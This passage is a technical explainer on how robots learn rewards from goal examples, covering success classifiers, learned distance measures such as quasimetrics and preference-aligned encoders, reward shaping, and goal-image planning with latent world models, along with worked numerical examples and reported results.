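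The robot asks about the image that the classifier rates most likely to be a success. Standard active learning would choose the image whose classification is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well. Suppose the classifier gives 0.5 to a shelf half in shadow and 0.98 to a mug held up to the lens. Asking about the shelf would make the classifier more accurate, but the robot is learning to hold the mug up to the lens, and only asking about the mug will stop it. Any state wrongly classified as a success must have a high score, so the robot can find these errors by asking about high-scoring states. Successes are also rare early in training, and these questions are more likely to find them.

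The questions can be combined with VICE. A "no" adds nothing, because VICE already counts every visited state as a failure. A "yes" adds the state to the examples, which helps keep the classifier from learning to reject a success that the original photographs did not include. Singh and colleagues also switched to a learning algorithm that reuses old experience. The VICE classifier also needs an action, which a photograph does not show, so they filled one in from the current policy.

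They tested the methods on a real robot arm that received only camera images, with 80 examples per task. Each success rate comes from ten trials, and the question counts apply only to the methods that use questions.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | Classifier trained once | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
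| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labeled at most 0.4 percent of the states the robot passed through. Ten trials is a small sample, but the combination also did best in simulation, where the researchers repeated each training run five times and started from only ten examples.

Unlike a single goal image, a classifier can represent a goal that can be met in several ways, as the book task shows. The shelf had several empty slots, the examples showed books in more than one of them, and the trained robot usually chose the nearest. In the cloth task, the researchers also tried a hand-written reward for moving the gripper to the right position. The robot moved it there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped.

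### Predicting future success directly

Both methods first learn a reward and then use a second algorithm to find actions that lead to it. In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues merged the two steps in a method called recursive classification of examples. Its classifier estimates whether an action will lead to success later, rather than whether the current state is a success.

Write P(s, a) for the probability that the robot will be in a success state at a randomly chosen later moment if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Sooner moments count for more: the moment k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1 and k = 0 is the present. Separating the present from the rest gives

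P(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(e = 1 | s) + γ · E[P(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and E is the average over them. The ordinary Bellman equation, on which much of reinforcement learning rests, has the same shape:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

The two match if the reward r(s) is (1 − γ) · p(e = 1 | s). An ordinary algorithm would need to know that reward, but the robot has only examples. Eysenbach and colleagues solve this problem in three steps.

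1. They define a classifier C(s, a) that maximizes the average of P · log C + log(1 − C) over everything the robot has recorded. The best C satisfies C / (1 − C) = P, so anyone who has the classifier can read off the probability of future success.
2. They replace P in this formula with the right-hand side of its own equation. One part now contains the unknown p(e = 1 | s). The other contains P for the next step, which the current classifier can estimate as w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)).
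3. They use Bayes' rule to remove the unknown. Recorded states, weighted by their probability of success, have the same distribution as the examples, so an average over the examples can take the place of the first part.

The classifier is then trained to maximize

(1 − γ) · E[log C(s, a)] over the examples + E[γ · w · log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a))] over the recorded steps.

(The third step also produces a constant, the overall frequency of success, which the final formula drops. This rescales every estimate equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best.)

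In effect, each example gets the label 1 and each recorded step gets the label γw / (1 + γw). Suppose γ is 0.9 and the classifier gives 1/3 for the next step, with the mug just above the shelf. Then w = 0.5, and the label for the current step is 0.45 / 1.45, or about 0.31. This label converts back to a P of 0.45, which is 0.9 times the next step's 0.5. Values of P therefore spread backwards from the examples one step at a time, as reward does under the Bellman equation.

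In seven simulated tasks with 200 examples each, the method did better than every alternative, including VICE. It learned to move an object between bins and to hammer in a nail, two tasks on which the alternatives made no progress. In another task, the robot succeeded in reaching for an object whose size changed with every attempt, even though it could never reproduce an example exactly. This suggests that the classifier had learned something more general than the examples. One example worked about as well as 200 for opening a drawer.

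The method's probabilities are poorly calibrated, so they are better for choosing between actions than for deciding whether the job is done. The method also failed on versions of the harder tasks that used camera images, and these are the tasks a kitchen robot would face.

### What the methods assume about the examples

Step 3 estimates how often the person was in each state from the robot's own practice, which can make a high shelf look better than a low one. As Eysenbach and colleagues show, VICE has the same problem. Apart from a constant, the score it learns for a state is

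p(e = 1 | s) · p_U(s) / q(s),

where p_U(s) is how often the person was in the state and q(s) how often the robot was. The two frequencies can't stay equal throughout training, because q changes as the robot learns and p_U doesn't.

The robot could instead prepare for the worst. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse a version in which an imaginary opponent chooses p_U to make the policy look as bad as possible. The opponent gives little weight to the successes the robot reaches often and more to those it neglects, so the best policy spreads its visits over many examples. Mathematically, the robot then minimizes the squared Hellinger distance between its own distribution of states p and that of the examples q,

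H² = ∫ (√p(s) − √q(s))² ds.

Their ordinary method behaved similarly when the robot kept collecting new data. In a small navigation task with two groups of success states, a robot trained on fixed data went to the nearer group. When it collected new data, its frequent visits to the nearer group lowered that group's score, and it learned to visit both. Visiting both is useful if some examples might be wrong, but a person who is happy with either shelf has no reason to want the robot to alternate. The proof that the two methods agree assumes a policy that can spend all its time in success states, which is rarely possible.

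It also matters when the person takes the photograph. For jobs that must succeed once, the derivation of VICE assumes that every example comes from the first moment of success, which in the kitchen is when the last mug lands on the shelf. A photograph taken an hour later may show a lamp on and plates on the counter. Recursive classification failed when the researchers gave it states from throughout expert demonstrations instead of only from the end.

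Asking a person to label which states are successes avoids part of the problem, because the labels describe states that the robot itself has reached, but it depends on those labels being correct.

### Success classifiers on working robots

The idea reached many laboratories through *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a free software package for training real robots. Its reward can come from a plain classifier, from VICE or from a hand-written rule. With the plain classifier, a robot arm learned to press a cable into a clip in 31 minutes and to move an object between two bins, there and back, in 105 minutes. Both policies succeeded in all 100 trials.

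Its successor, HIL-SERL, also relies on a classifier that the engineer trains in advance, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A person steers the robot through the task for about five minutes to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, then adds more of the kind the classifier gets wrong, if any. The classifier is usually more than 95 percent accurate on test images. The reward is 1 when it classifies an image as a success and 0 otherwise, without the logarithm. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the robots reached a 100 percent success rate at inserting memory cards, assembling shelves and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Imitation learning with a similar amount of human data had success rates of 29 percent on the memory cards and 8 percent on the Jenga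 tower.

This method resembles the one that scored 0 percent in 2019, but the conditions are different. A person who knows which mistakes to expect collects the failure examples, using the same arm and cameras that the robot will use. The robot also starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and in most tasks a person corrects it during training, so it is less likely to reach states that the classifier has never seen. A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't measure progress, so the demonstrations and corrections have to provide the guidance that the log-probability was meant to give. The success of these systems is therefore good evidence that a classifier can recognize the end of a narrow task, but it provides little evidence about whether examples of success are enough on their own.

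Fixed classifiers were still in use in the autumn of 2026, alongside general-purpose reward models built on vision-language models, such as *RoboReward* (2026). *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, because success looks so different in each, and gives a reward when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.85. *WoVR+* (2026) uses classifiers to train policies inside a world model. It labels every frame from the first moment of success onward as a success, and all other frames, including those from failed attempts, as failures. Once the classifier classifies a frame as a success, the reward stays on for the rest of the attempt. This prevents the reward from flickering, but a single false positive makes a failed attempt count as a success.

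A fixed classifier also becomes less accurate when the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the scene twice while robots were learning to push candy and put away medicine boxes. They measured how well the classifier agreed with an operator who confirmed successes during training. The fixed classifier's agreement fell to about 46 percent in the first task and 40 percent in the second, on a measure where guessing scores 50. A classifier that kept learning from the operator's confirmations ended at about 96 and 91 percent.

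The classifier updates are cautious. An image counts as a success only if a person confirms it, so the classifier can't reinforce its own false positives. Every other image provisionally counts as a failure. A new version of the classifier goes into use only if it scores above 92 percent on held-out test images, and it is then blended in gradually. The robot gets a reward only after the classifier gives a probability of success above 0.95 for two frames in a row. Under changed lighting, the complete system succeeded in 93 percent of trials with the candy and 73 percent with the boxes. Without classifier updates, the figures were 70 and 47 percent.

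The old difficulty with VICE returns here, because a success that the operator doesn't confirm becomes a failure in the training data. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect with a formula. For an image o,

P(confirmed | o) = q(o) · P(success | o),

where q(o) is now the probability that the operator confirms a success that looks like o. If q is the same for all images, the classifier underestimates success but still ranks states correctly. Suppose, however, that the operator confirms 90 percent of successes in daylight and only 30 percent at dusk. A finished shelf at dusk then scores 0.3, while a daylight image that shows a success only half the time scores 0.45. The agreement figures can't reveal such an error, because they use the same confirmations as the training.

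## Measuring distance to a target in learned features

Measuring distance between embeddings requires only the target states, whereas a success classifier also needs examples of failure. But the encoder's training determines which differences between two images count as large, and researchers have mainly used four kinds.

| What the encoder learns to do | States that come out close | Typical error |
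|---|---|---|
| Rebuild images | States that look alike | A change of light counts for more than a missing mug |
| Recognize which moments lie close in time | States that soon follow one another in recordings | Anything that usually changes during the job counts as progress |
| Estimate the number of steps between states | States the robot can move between quickly | Routes missing from the recordings count as impossible |
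| Match people's comparisons | States that a person finds about equally good | Details that never varied in the comparisons go unnoticed |

### Rebuilding images

The two networks that Nair and colleagues trained to compress and rebuild images, an encoder and a decoder, form a variational autoencoder. For an image x, the encoder gives a range of likely embeddings z instead of just one. Training minimizes

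−E[log p(x | z)] + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's probability for each embedding, p(x | z) is the decoder's probability for the original image, and p(z) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the KL term. This term keeps the embeddings of different images from scattering, so that nearby embeddings tend to produce similar images. Ordinary autoencoders lack it, and Nair and colleagues found that distances in their embeddings often led to no meaningful behaviour.

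A real robot arm using the variational version learned to push a puck to the position shown in a goal image. Over 15 trials, the puck ended an average of 4.5 centimetres from the goal, versus 14.9 centimetres with a method that compared images pixel by pixel. In a simulated task with two pucks, the variational version even did better than a method that was given the pucks' true positions, probably because a reward based on those positions had spots where the robot got stuck.

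The weakness is that the loss adds up errors over all the pixels. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels. Moving a mug changes 200 of them by 1 unit each, and switching on a lamp changes all of them by 0.2. The squared errors add up to 200 for the mug and 400 for the lamp, so an embedding with room for only one of the two facts will record the lamp. As a robot improves, it also reaches states that were not in the encoder's training images, and their embeddings may be arbitrary. Nair and colleagues therefore kept training the encoder on what the robot saw.

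### Moments that lie close in time

Time-contrastive networks, which Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues introduced in 2017, learn from the order of events in videos. For a frame x, a frame x⁺ from about the same moment and a frame x⁻ from a different one, a typical loss is

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² − ‖f(x) − f(x⁻)‖² + m).

The loss reaches zero once x⁻ is at least the margin m farther from x than x⁺ is. A lamp that stays on throughout the video doesn't help distinguish one moment from another, so training does little to make the encoder represent it.

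VIP, by Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2023), applied a related idea to a large collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. Its loss favours distances that shrink steadily towards the last frame g of a clip, roughly according to the rule

d(xₜ, g) = 1 + γ · d(xₜ₊₁, g).

With γ at 0.9, the last four frames would lie at distances of 2.71, 1.9, 1 and 0. The aim was an encoder that a robot could use with its own goal image, without first collecting its own videos.

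Anything that reliably changes during a job can be mistaken for progress. If the people in the videos always switch on the light when they finish, a kitchen with the light on will be scored as closer to finished. The order of events also doesn't show what a person would object to along the way. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested an encoder that had learned from 500 demonstrations to line up matching stages of different videos. In one task, a simulated person wanted objects pushed to a goal area together instead of one at a time. The encoder's reward rose as the scene grew closer to the goal image, even in videos that violated this preference.

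An agent can also learn closeness in time from its own wandering. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, treated states as points in a network, linked by how often the agent moves from one to the other. The graph Laplacian is a matrix that describes such a network, and some of its eigenvectors place well-connected points near each other. For large networks, Wu and colleagues approximated these eigenvectors by training an encoder f to minimize

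½ · E‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + β · E[(f(u) · f(v))² − ‖f(u)‖² − ‖f(v)‖² + k].

The states s and s′ are consecutive, u and v are independent random states, and k is the number of dimensions in the embedding. The term before the plus sign pulls consecutive states together. On its own it would give every state the same embedding, which the rest of the loss prevents. In a grid world with two rooms, the learned distance reflected the path through the door rather than the straight line through the wall. However, the distances depend on how the agent explored. An agent that moves at random rarely finds a narrow door, so two rooms can end up far apart in the embedding even if the shortest path between them takes only a few steps.

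### Twelve metres around a wall

Suppose two points on either side of a wall are 1 metre apart in a straight line but 12 metres apart on foot, and the robot covers 1 metre per step. A distance based on position is 1, but the robot needs 12 steps to get from one point to the other, so 12 is the useful distance for it.

Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call it the minimum action distance, the smallest number of actions that can take the agent from one state to another. Nobody can read it off a camera image, but recordings limit it. If a recording passes through s and reaches s′ n steps later, n steps are enough. For each such pair, the loss is

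(‖f(s) − f(s′)‖ − n)² / n² + max(0, ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖ − n)² / n².

The part after the plus sign applies only when the learned distance exceeds n, so an overestimate adds twice as much to the loss as an equally large underestimate. If one recording takes 12 steps to get around the wall and another takes 20, the loss for this pair is lowest at a distance of about 13.2, below the average of 16. That estimate is still too high, and it would be even higher if nobody had recorded the short way round.

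The minimum action distance also doesn't account for how likely an outcome is. If a robot throws a mug at a shelf and the mug lands upright one time in a hundred, the distance from holding the mug to having it upright on the shelf is still one step. Steccanella and Jonsson acknowledge that their measure may be uninformative when actions have very random results.

### A cup that cannot be mended

Breaking a cup takes one step, while mending it may be impossible. A symmetric distance must give both changes the same length. If that length is 1, a robot whose target is a whole cup on the shelf will break the cup to save two steps, because the broken cup is only 1 away from the target. If such lengths are very large, a robot asked for a broken egg in a bowl will treat that target as out of reach, although cracking an egg is as easy as breaking a cup. Steccanella and Jonsson's distance is symmetric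 and is meant to match the length of the shorter direction, so a robot using it would make the mistake with the cup. The Laplacian method averages the two directions.

A quasimetric is a distance that need not be symmetric, so the distance from s to g may differ from the distance from g to s. It is never negative, it is zero from a state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) explains this inequality as meaning that the distance between two states is no greater than the sum of their distances to a waypoint.

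Quasimetric reinforcement learning, introduced in 2023, uses a network whose output is a quasimetric whatever its settings. Training maximizes the average distance between states and goals,

max E[d(s, g)], subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025) calls the two demands local consistency and global separation. Suppose no recording contains the whole trip around a wall, but one takes 7 steps from the near side to the end of the wall, and another takes 5 steps from there to the far side. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the near side to the far side can be at most 7 + 5 = 12, and maximization pushes it up to 12 if the recordings offer no shorter way. The straight-line distance of 1 would also satisfy every constraint, but maximization rules it out.

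A recording of the cup breaking limits the distance from whole to broken to 1. No recording shows a cup being mended, so nothing limits the distance in the other direction, and training makes it as large as the network allows. The same is true of a trip through a door that nobody happened to use, because the recordings can't show whether a trip is impossible or only untried.

### Quasimetrics since 2025

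Several newer methods build on this idea. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) replaces the symmetric distance of the 2022 method with a quasimetric and adds a loss that pushes randomly chosen pairs of states apart. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties distance to the value V of a state, the discounted reward an agent can expect when its goal is g:

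V(s) = V(g) · exp(−d(s, g)).

A state worth half as much as the goal therefore lies at a distance of log 2, or about 0.69. The method learns from stretches of several steps at a time. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports that this helps with distant goals, including in tasks with camera images. According to the paper, it also requires stronger assumptions than learning one step at a time, and results can suffer when the true costs don't form a quasimetric.

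In October 2026, Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, added information about which movements are possible. A car cannot slide sideways, but it can turn, drive forward, turn back and reverse, and end up slightly to one side of where it started. The 2023 method constrains distances only along recorded steps. A later method, EikHiQRL, assumes that the agent can move equally fast in every direction. Yamada and colleagues estimate from the recordings which changes of position δ the agent can achieve in a fixed number of steps, and require that

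max over δ of (−∇d(s, g) · δ) = 1,

where ∇d is the slope of the distance at s. In words, the best available manoeuvre should bring the agent exactly one unit closer. Near walls, a penalty discourages distances that shrink in the direction of the wall.

They tested the method, called ReQRL, in simulated mazes. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal in the largest mazes when the recordings contained only short segments of routes. GAS is a strong method that doesn't use quasimetrics.

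| Agent | 2023 method | EikHiQRL | GAS | ReQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 59% | 60% | 71% | 81% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0% | 41% | 72% | 67% |
| Humanoid | 0% | 66% | 83% | 79% |
| Car | – | 5% | 31% | 45% |

The advantage over EikHiQRL is largest for the car, as expected from the argument about manoeuvres. In the same mazes, the humanoid touched a wall in 7 percent of time steps with ReQRL and 27 percent with the 2023 method. However, Yamada and colleagues chose the coordinates in which the distance was measured, so the encoder never had to find the agent's position in an image. The result is good evidence that distances can reflect walls and steering, but it doesn't show that they would be unaffected by irrelevant visual details such as a lamp.

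### Distance as a bonus and distance as the goal

A flawed distance does much less harm if it only supplements a true reward. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999, adds a bonus to each step from s to s′:

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state, such as the negative distance −d(s, g). When the bonuses are discounted and added up, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the starting state s₀ is left:

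F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀) = d(s₀, g).

Every policy gains the same total amount, so the policy that was best under the true reward is still best.

The wall example shows the difference when we use the misleading straight-line distance, set γ to 0.9, and give a true reward of 1 for reaching the far side. The robot can stay where it is, 1 metre from the goal, or walk 5.5 metres along the wall, 1 metre around its end and 5.5 metres back along the other side.

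| Discounted total | Staying put | Walking round |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.31 |
| Shaping bonus | 1 | 1 |
| Negative distance as the only reward | −10 | −22.6 |

With the bonus, walking round the wall is still better than staying by 0.31. With distance as the only reward, even a perfect planner stays at the wall, because the detour first takes it more than 5 metres from the goal. Raising γ to 0.99 would make the robot take the detour, since the total discounted penalty is then 100 for staying and about 35 for walking round. But raising γ doesn't help when a failure has the same embedding as the target, as the shelf of cracked mugs does.

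Steccanella and Jonsson tried shaping in four classic control problems. In one, the true reward was for balancing a pole on a cart, but their target state also put the cart exactly in the centre. This poorly chosen target didn't speed up learning, but it did no harm. In another, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill. There the target matched the task, and shaping sped up learning and improved the final result.

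Shaping needs a true reward to preserve, and a robot that has only photographs doesn't have one. A success classifier could supply the reward, but shaping would then preserve the classifier's mistakes too. The guarantee also covers only bonuses of this exact form. Wu and colleagues gave their agents an equal mix of the negative distance and a reward for arrival, which worked well in their mazes but can change which policy is best.

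### Learning what people consider similar

Distances that account for walls still leave out what a person cares about. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argue that training tasks such as predicting movement only shift the designer's work from choosing features by hand to inventing a task that happens to produce the right ones. They propose asking people directly what matters before teaching the robot any particular job.

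Captions are one source of human judgement that is easy to collect. Yu and colleagues describe RoboCLIP, a 2023 system that scores a video by how well its embedding matches the embedding of a sentence describing the goal. But a caption such as "mugs on the shelf" leaves out most of what a particular person wants.

Tian and colleagues framed the problem as one of comparing videos. For an encoder f, they consider all triplets of videos i, j and k in which i is closer to j than to k in f's feature space. Two encoders agree if they give the same triplets. The representation alignment problem is to find an encoder for the robot that agrees as far as possible with the one a person implicitly uses.

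Nobody can inspect the person's encoder or ask about every triplet, so the method, called RAPL, works from a sample. The person ranks three videos from best to worst. The method takes the best video i as the reference point and assumes that the runner-up j resembles it more than the worst one k does. It then adjusts the encoder to make the person's rankings probable under

P(j is closer than k) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))).

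If the distances are 1 and 3, the probability is 0.88. The opposite ranking would have a probability of only 0.12, and training would change the embeddings to raise it. If the person likes mugs on the lower shelf almost as much as on the upper one, this training tends to bring the embeddings of the two arrangements closer together, which training to reconstruct images would not do.

The distance between two videos comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. Each video is a set of embeddings, one per frame, and each frame carries an equal share of the weight. A plan μ states how much weight moves from each frame t of one video to each frame t′ of the other, and c is the cost of moving one unit, based on how different the two embeddings are. The best plan μ* minimizes the total cost, which serves as the distance. (The 2024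 version of the paper prints this distance with a minus sign, which would reverse it.)

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with the robot's two frames at 0 and 4 and the demonstration's at 1 and 4. Matching 0 with 1 and 4 with 4 costs ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5, while the other pairing costs ½ · 4 + ½ · 3 = 3.5. The distance is therefore 0.5. The robot's reward for a frame is its share of this cost with a minus sign,

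r(t) = −Σ c(f(xₜ), f(x⁺ₜ′)) · μ*(t, t′), summed over the frames t′ of the demonstration x⁺,

which gives −0.5 for the first frame and 0 for the second.

Matching whole videos lets the reward cover how the end state is reached as well as the end state itself. But the person has to supply demonstrations, and the calculation ignores the order of the frames. If a video of someone taking the mugs off the shelf is the exact reverse of the demonstration, the distance between the two is zero.

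### Tests with simulated and real preferences

In the 2023 experiments, a program with a known reward simulated the person. Tian and colleagues started with an image-recognition network and retrained only its last layer, using 150 ranked triplets. The videos to match came from ten expert demonstrations. In the most realistic task, a simulated robot arm had to push two objects to a goal area together.

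The arm succeeded about 70 percent of the time, roughly as often as with the true reward. No alternative got much above 10 percent. Some alternatives used the same transport calculation with other encoders, so the calculation alone doesn't explain the success. Another was a conventional reward model, which learned a score directly from the same 150 triplets and mostly responded to irrelevant parts of the image. RAPL's success rate fell to 65 percent with 100 triplets, 58 percent with 50 and 45 percent with 25. The reward also worked for a different model of robot arm without retraining.

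These policies received the true positions of the objects, so the experiment tested the reward and not the robot's ability to act on camera images. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a real arm that worked from images and had learned from 100 demonstrations per task. A real person ranked videos of its behaviour 20 times per task. The researchers used the resulting reward to produce 200 artificial rankings and adjusted the arm's policy to fit them. The table shows how often the person approved of the arm's behaviour in 15 trials.

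| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Conventional reward model, 20 rankings | Conventional reward model, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Put a fork in a bowl gently | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Hold a bag of chips by its edge | 40% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

With so few trials, a gap of ten percentage points amounts to only one or two attempts, so RAPL did not clearly beat the conventional model with 60 rankings on the cup or the fork. Its improvement over the original policy is more convincing. R3M, an encoder trained partly by time contrast on videos of people, scored 40, 0 and 10 percent in place of the aligned encoder. For these tasks at least, the robot learned something about people's wishes from 20 rankings that it did not get from an encoder trained on a large collection of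 videos of people.

The training can still go wrong unnoticed. Bobu and Peng point out that when a person's answers don't fit the robot's features, the robot can't easily tell whether a feature is missing or the person made a mistake. A very flexible encoder may also find some way to fit every answer. If a person ranks a video low because one mug is chipped, and that mug is on the left, the encoder can fit the ranking by treating the left side of the shelf as bad.

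## Planning toward a goal image with a world model

A goal distance measures how close the kitchen robot is to a target state but does not specify what to do next. The robot can use a world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then choose the one that should end nearest the target. Unlike learning a policy by trial and error, this kind of planning needs no practice at the particular task, so the robot can start as soon as a person gives it a photograph of a new goal.

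### One round of planning

Most recent world models of this type predict embeddings instead of images, which saves the work of drawing every pixel. Researchers call this latent planning. Alongside the encoder f, a second network, the predictor, takes an embedding and an action and returns the next embedding. With a current image o and a goal image o_g, the robot proceeds as follows:

1. It encodes both images, which gives z = f(o) and z_g = f(o_g).
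2. It draws a few hundred random sequences of H actions.
3. For each sequence, it applies the predictor H times, feeding each predicted embedding back in, and ends with a predicted final embedding ẑ.
4. It scores the sequence by its goal distance, C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖².
5. It keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, works out the mean and spread of their actions, and draws a new batch around that mean. It repeats steps 3 to 5 several times.
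6. It carries out some or all of the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts again.

The search in steps 2 to 5 is the cross-entropy method. Acting on a plan and then replanning from a new image is model predictive control, and it keeps the predictor's errors from accumulating over the whole task.

Suppose the robot has to slide a mug 30 centimetres along the shelf, and the embedding is simply the mug's position. It tries pushes of 0, 10, 25 and 45 centimetres, which score 900, 400, 25 and 225. The best two, 25 and 45, have a mean of 35 and a spread of 10. The next four pushes, drawn around 35, might be 24, 31, 37 and 46. Now the best two are 24 and 31, with a mean of 27.5 and a spread of 3.5, so the search is closing in on 30. The search relies only on the scores, so if they are wrong, it will close in just as readily on a wrong answer.

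### DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained only the predictor and used an existing encoder, DINOv2, which had been trained on a very large collection of photographs. DINOv2 gives a separate embedding for each small patch of an image, which preserves information about where things are. The predictor was trained on recorded movements in simulated environments, without rewards or expert demonstrations. Given a goal image, the planner could steer through mazes, push a T-shaped block into position, and gather scattered particles into a square. On the hardest tasks, DINO-WM improved on earlier world models by 45 percent on average.

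V-JEPA 2, the system that moved objects with real robot arms, has an encoder trained on more than a million hours of video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Assran and colleagues then trained a predictor on only 62 hours of robot recordings, which had no labels for tasks or success. The system worked in places that were not in its training data, but it was given subgoals to plan with, so no single target had to guide the whole task.

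LeWorldModel is much smaller, and its encoder and predictor learn together from scratch. Training them together invites a failure called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding and the next embedding becomes trivially easy to predict. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent this with a loss of two terms,

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

The first term is the error in predicting the next embedding. The second pushes a batch of embeddings Z towards a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, which keeps them spread out. The model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. The table gives its success rate when the goal image came from 25 steps later in a recording.

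| Simulated task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into place | 96% | 74% |
| Reacher: move a two-jointed arm to a pose | 86% | 79% |
| Cube: carry a cube with a robot arm | 74% | 86% |
| TwoRoom: move a dot through a doorway | 87% | 100% |

LeWorldModel does worse than DINO-WM on TwoRoom, the simplest of the four. Maes and colleagues suspect the cause is the second loss term, which pushes representations of a two-dimensional world to spread across a 192-dimensional space. They also note that planning works only over short horizons.

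Both V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel are joint-embedding predictive architectures, a design from Yann LeCun's wider proposal for autonomous machines. LeWorldModel's loss does not require embeddings to be closer together when their states are fewer steps apart, but the planner relies on this property.

### Range: the distance stops growing

TwoRoom is a good test of that assumption because only the dot's position changes in the image. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) placed the dot at every feasible point on a fine grid and compared LeWorldModel's goal distance at each point with the length of the shortest path to the goal. For one start and goal that they examined closely, the rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, where 1 would mean that both measures ordered the points identically. Over the whole map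 it was −0.17, so a smaller goal distance was, if anything, weak evidence of a longer path.

Success fell from 91 percent for goals 25 steps away to 27 percent at 75 steps. In every failed attempt inspected, the dot got stuck in one region. Maps of the learned distance to the goal show that this happened because the distance has false low points away from the goal, such as in a far corner of the starting room, as well as the true one at the goal. In three of the failures, the dot stopped 83 to 109 pixels from the goal, and in two of these its position was among the 5 percent on the map with the lowest learned distance.

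Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured the same problem in a reproduction of LeWorldModel. The average distance between embeddings was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 20.0 at 60 to 80 units and 20.7 at 100 to 120. Beyond 150 units it fell to 19.9, so a planner that starts far from the goal can reduce the embedding distance it is minimizing by moving even farther away. Of 37 failed attempts at goals 100 steps away, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began.

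In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a ranking task to test whether longer training or a better encoder would solve this problem. They took a recorded state some number of moves from a goal, picked two of its neighbours, one truly closer to the goal than the other, and checked whether the closer one had the smaller goal distance. In a simulated maze, LeWorldModel's distance chose correctly 99 percent of the time one move from the goal and 59 percent at six moves, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy declined in much the same way with DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and three other image representations, including raw pixels. Ten rounds of training instead of one barely helped.

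One possible reason is that once a dot no longer overlaps the goal dot, the two images differ by the same number of pixels whether the dots are 20 or 200 pixels apart. An encoder can make feature distance grow with the gap between the dots over short ranges, but nothing in its training requires that distance to reflect the number of steps needed to get around a wall.

Sakib and colleagues also worked out what the loss of direction costs a planner. One of their maze goals lay 34 moves away, and the robot had 16 decisions, each covering about five moves. If a share p of the decisions brings the robot closer and the rest take it equally far back, the expected progress is

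16 · 5 · (2p − 1),

which reaches 34 only when p is about 0.71. LeWorldModel's figure was 48 percent. At about half, the robot wanders at random, and the number of decisions it needs grows with the square of the distance. It reached 13 percent of these goals. Doubling the planning horizon and drawing more than three times as many candidate plans raised success only to 28 percent, because a wider search still ranks its candidates by the same score.

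### Focus: the arm outweighs the object

Pushing the T-shaped block is hard for another reason, which is that the distance doesn't reliably show whether the block is closer to its goal. The distance still ranked neighbouring states correctly 74 percent of the time six moves from the goal, yet LeWorldModel solved only 5 percent of the tasks with goals 150 steps away. It often brought the pusher to its final position and left the block behind. When Sakib and colleagues checked the distance against the block's progress alone, it was right 54 percent of the time.

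An image distance adds up differences over the whole picture, and a robot arm takes up far more of the picture than a mug does. The goal distance might, for example, weight a centimetre of arm error three times as heavily as a centimetre of mug error.

| Final state | Arm error | Mug error | Goal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in place, mug 5 cm short of the shelf | 0 cm | 5 cm | 3 · 0 + 5 = 5 |
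| Mug on the shelf, arm 2 cm out of place | 2 cm | 0 cm | 3 · 2 + 0 = 6 |

The planner prefers the first state, in which the robot has struck the right pose and failed at the job.

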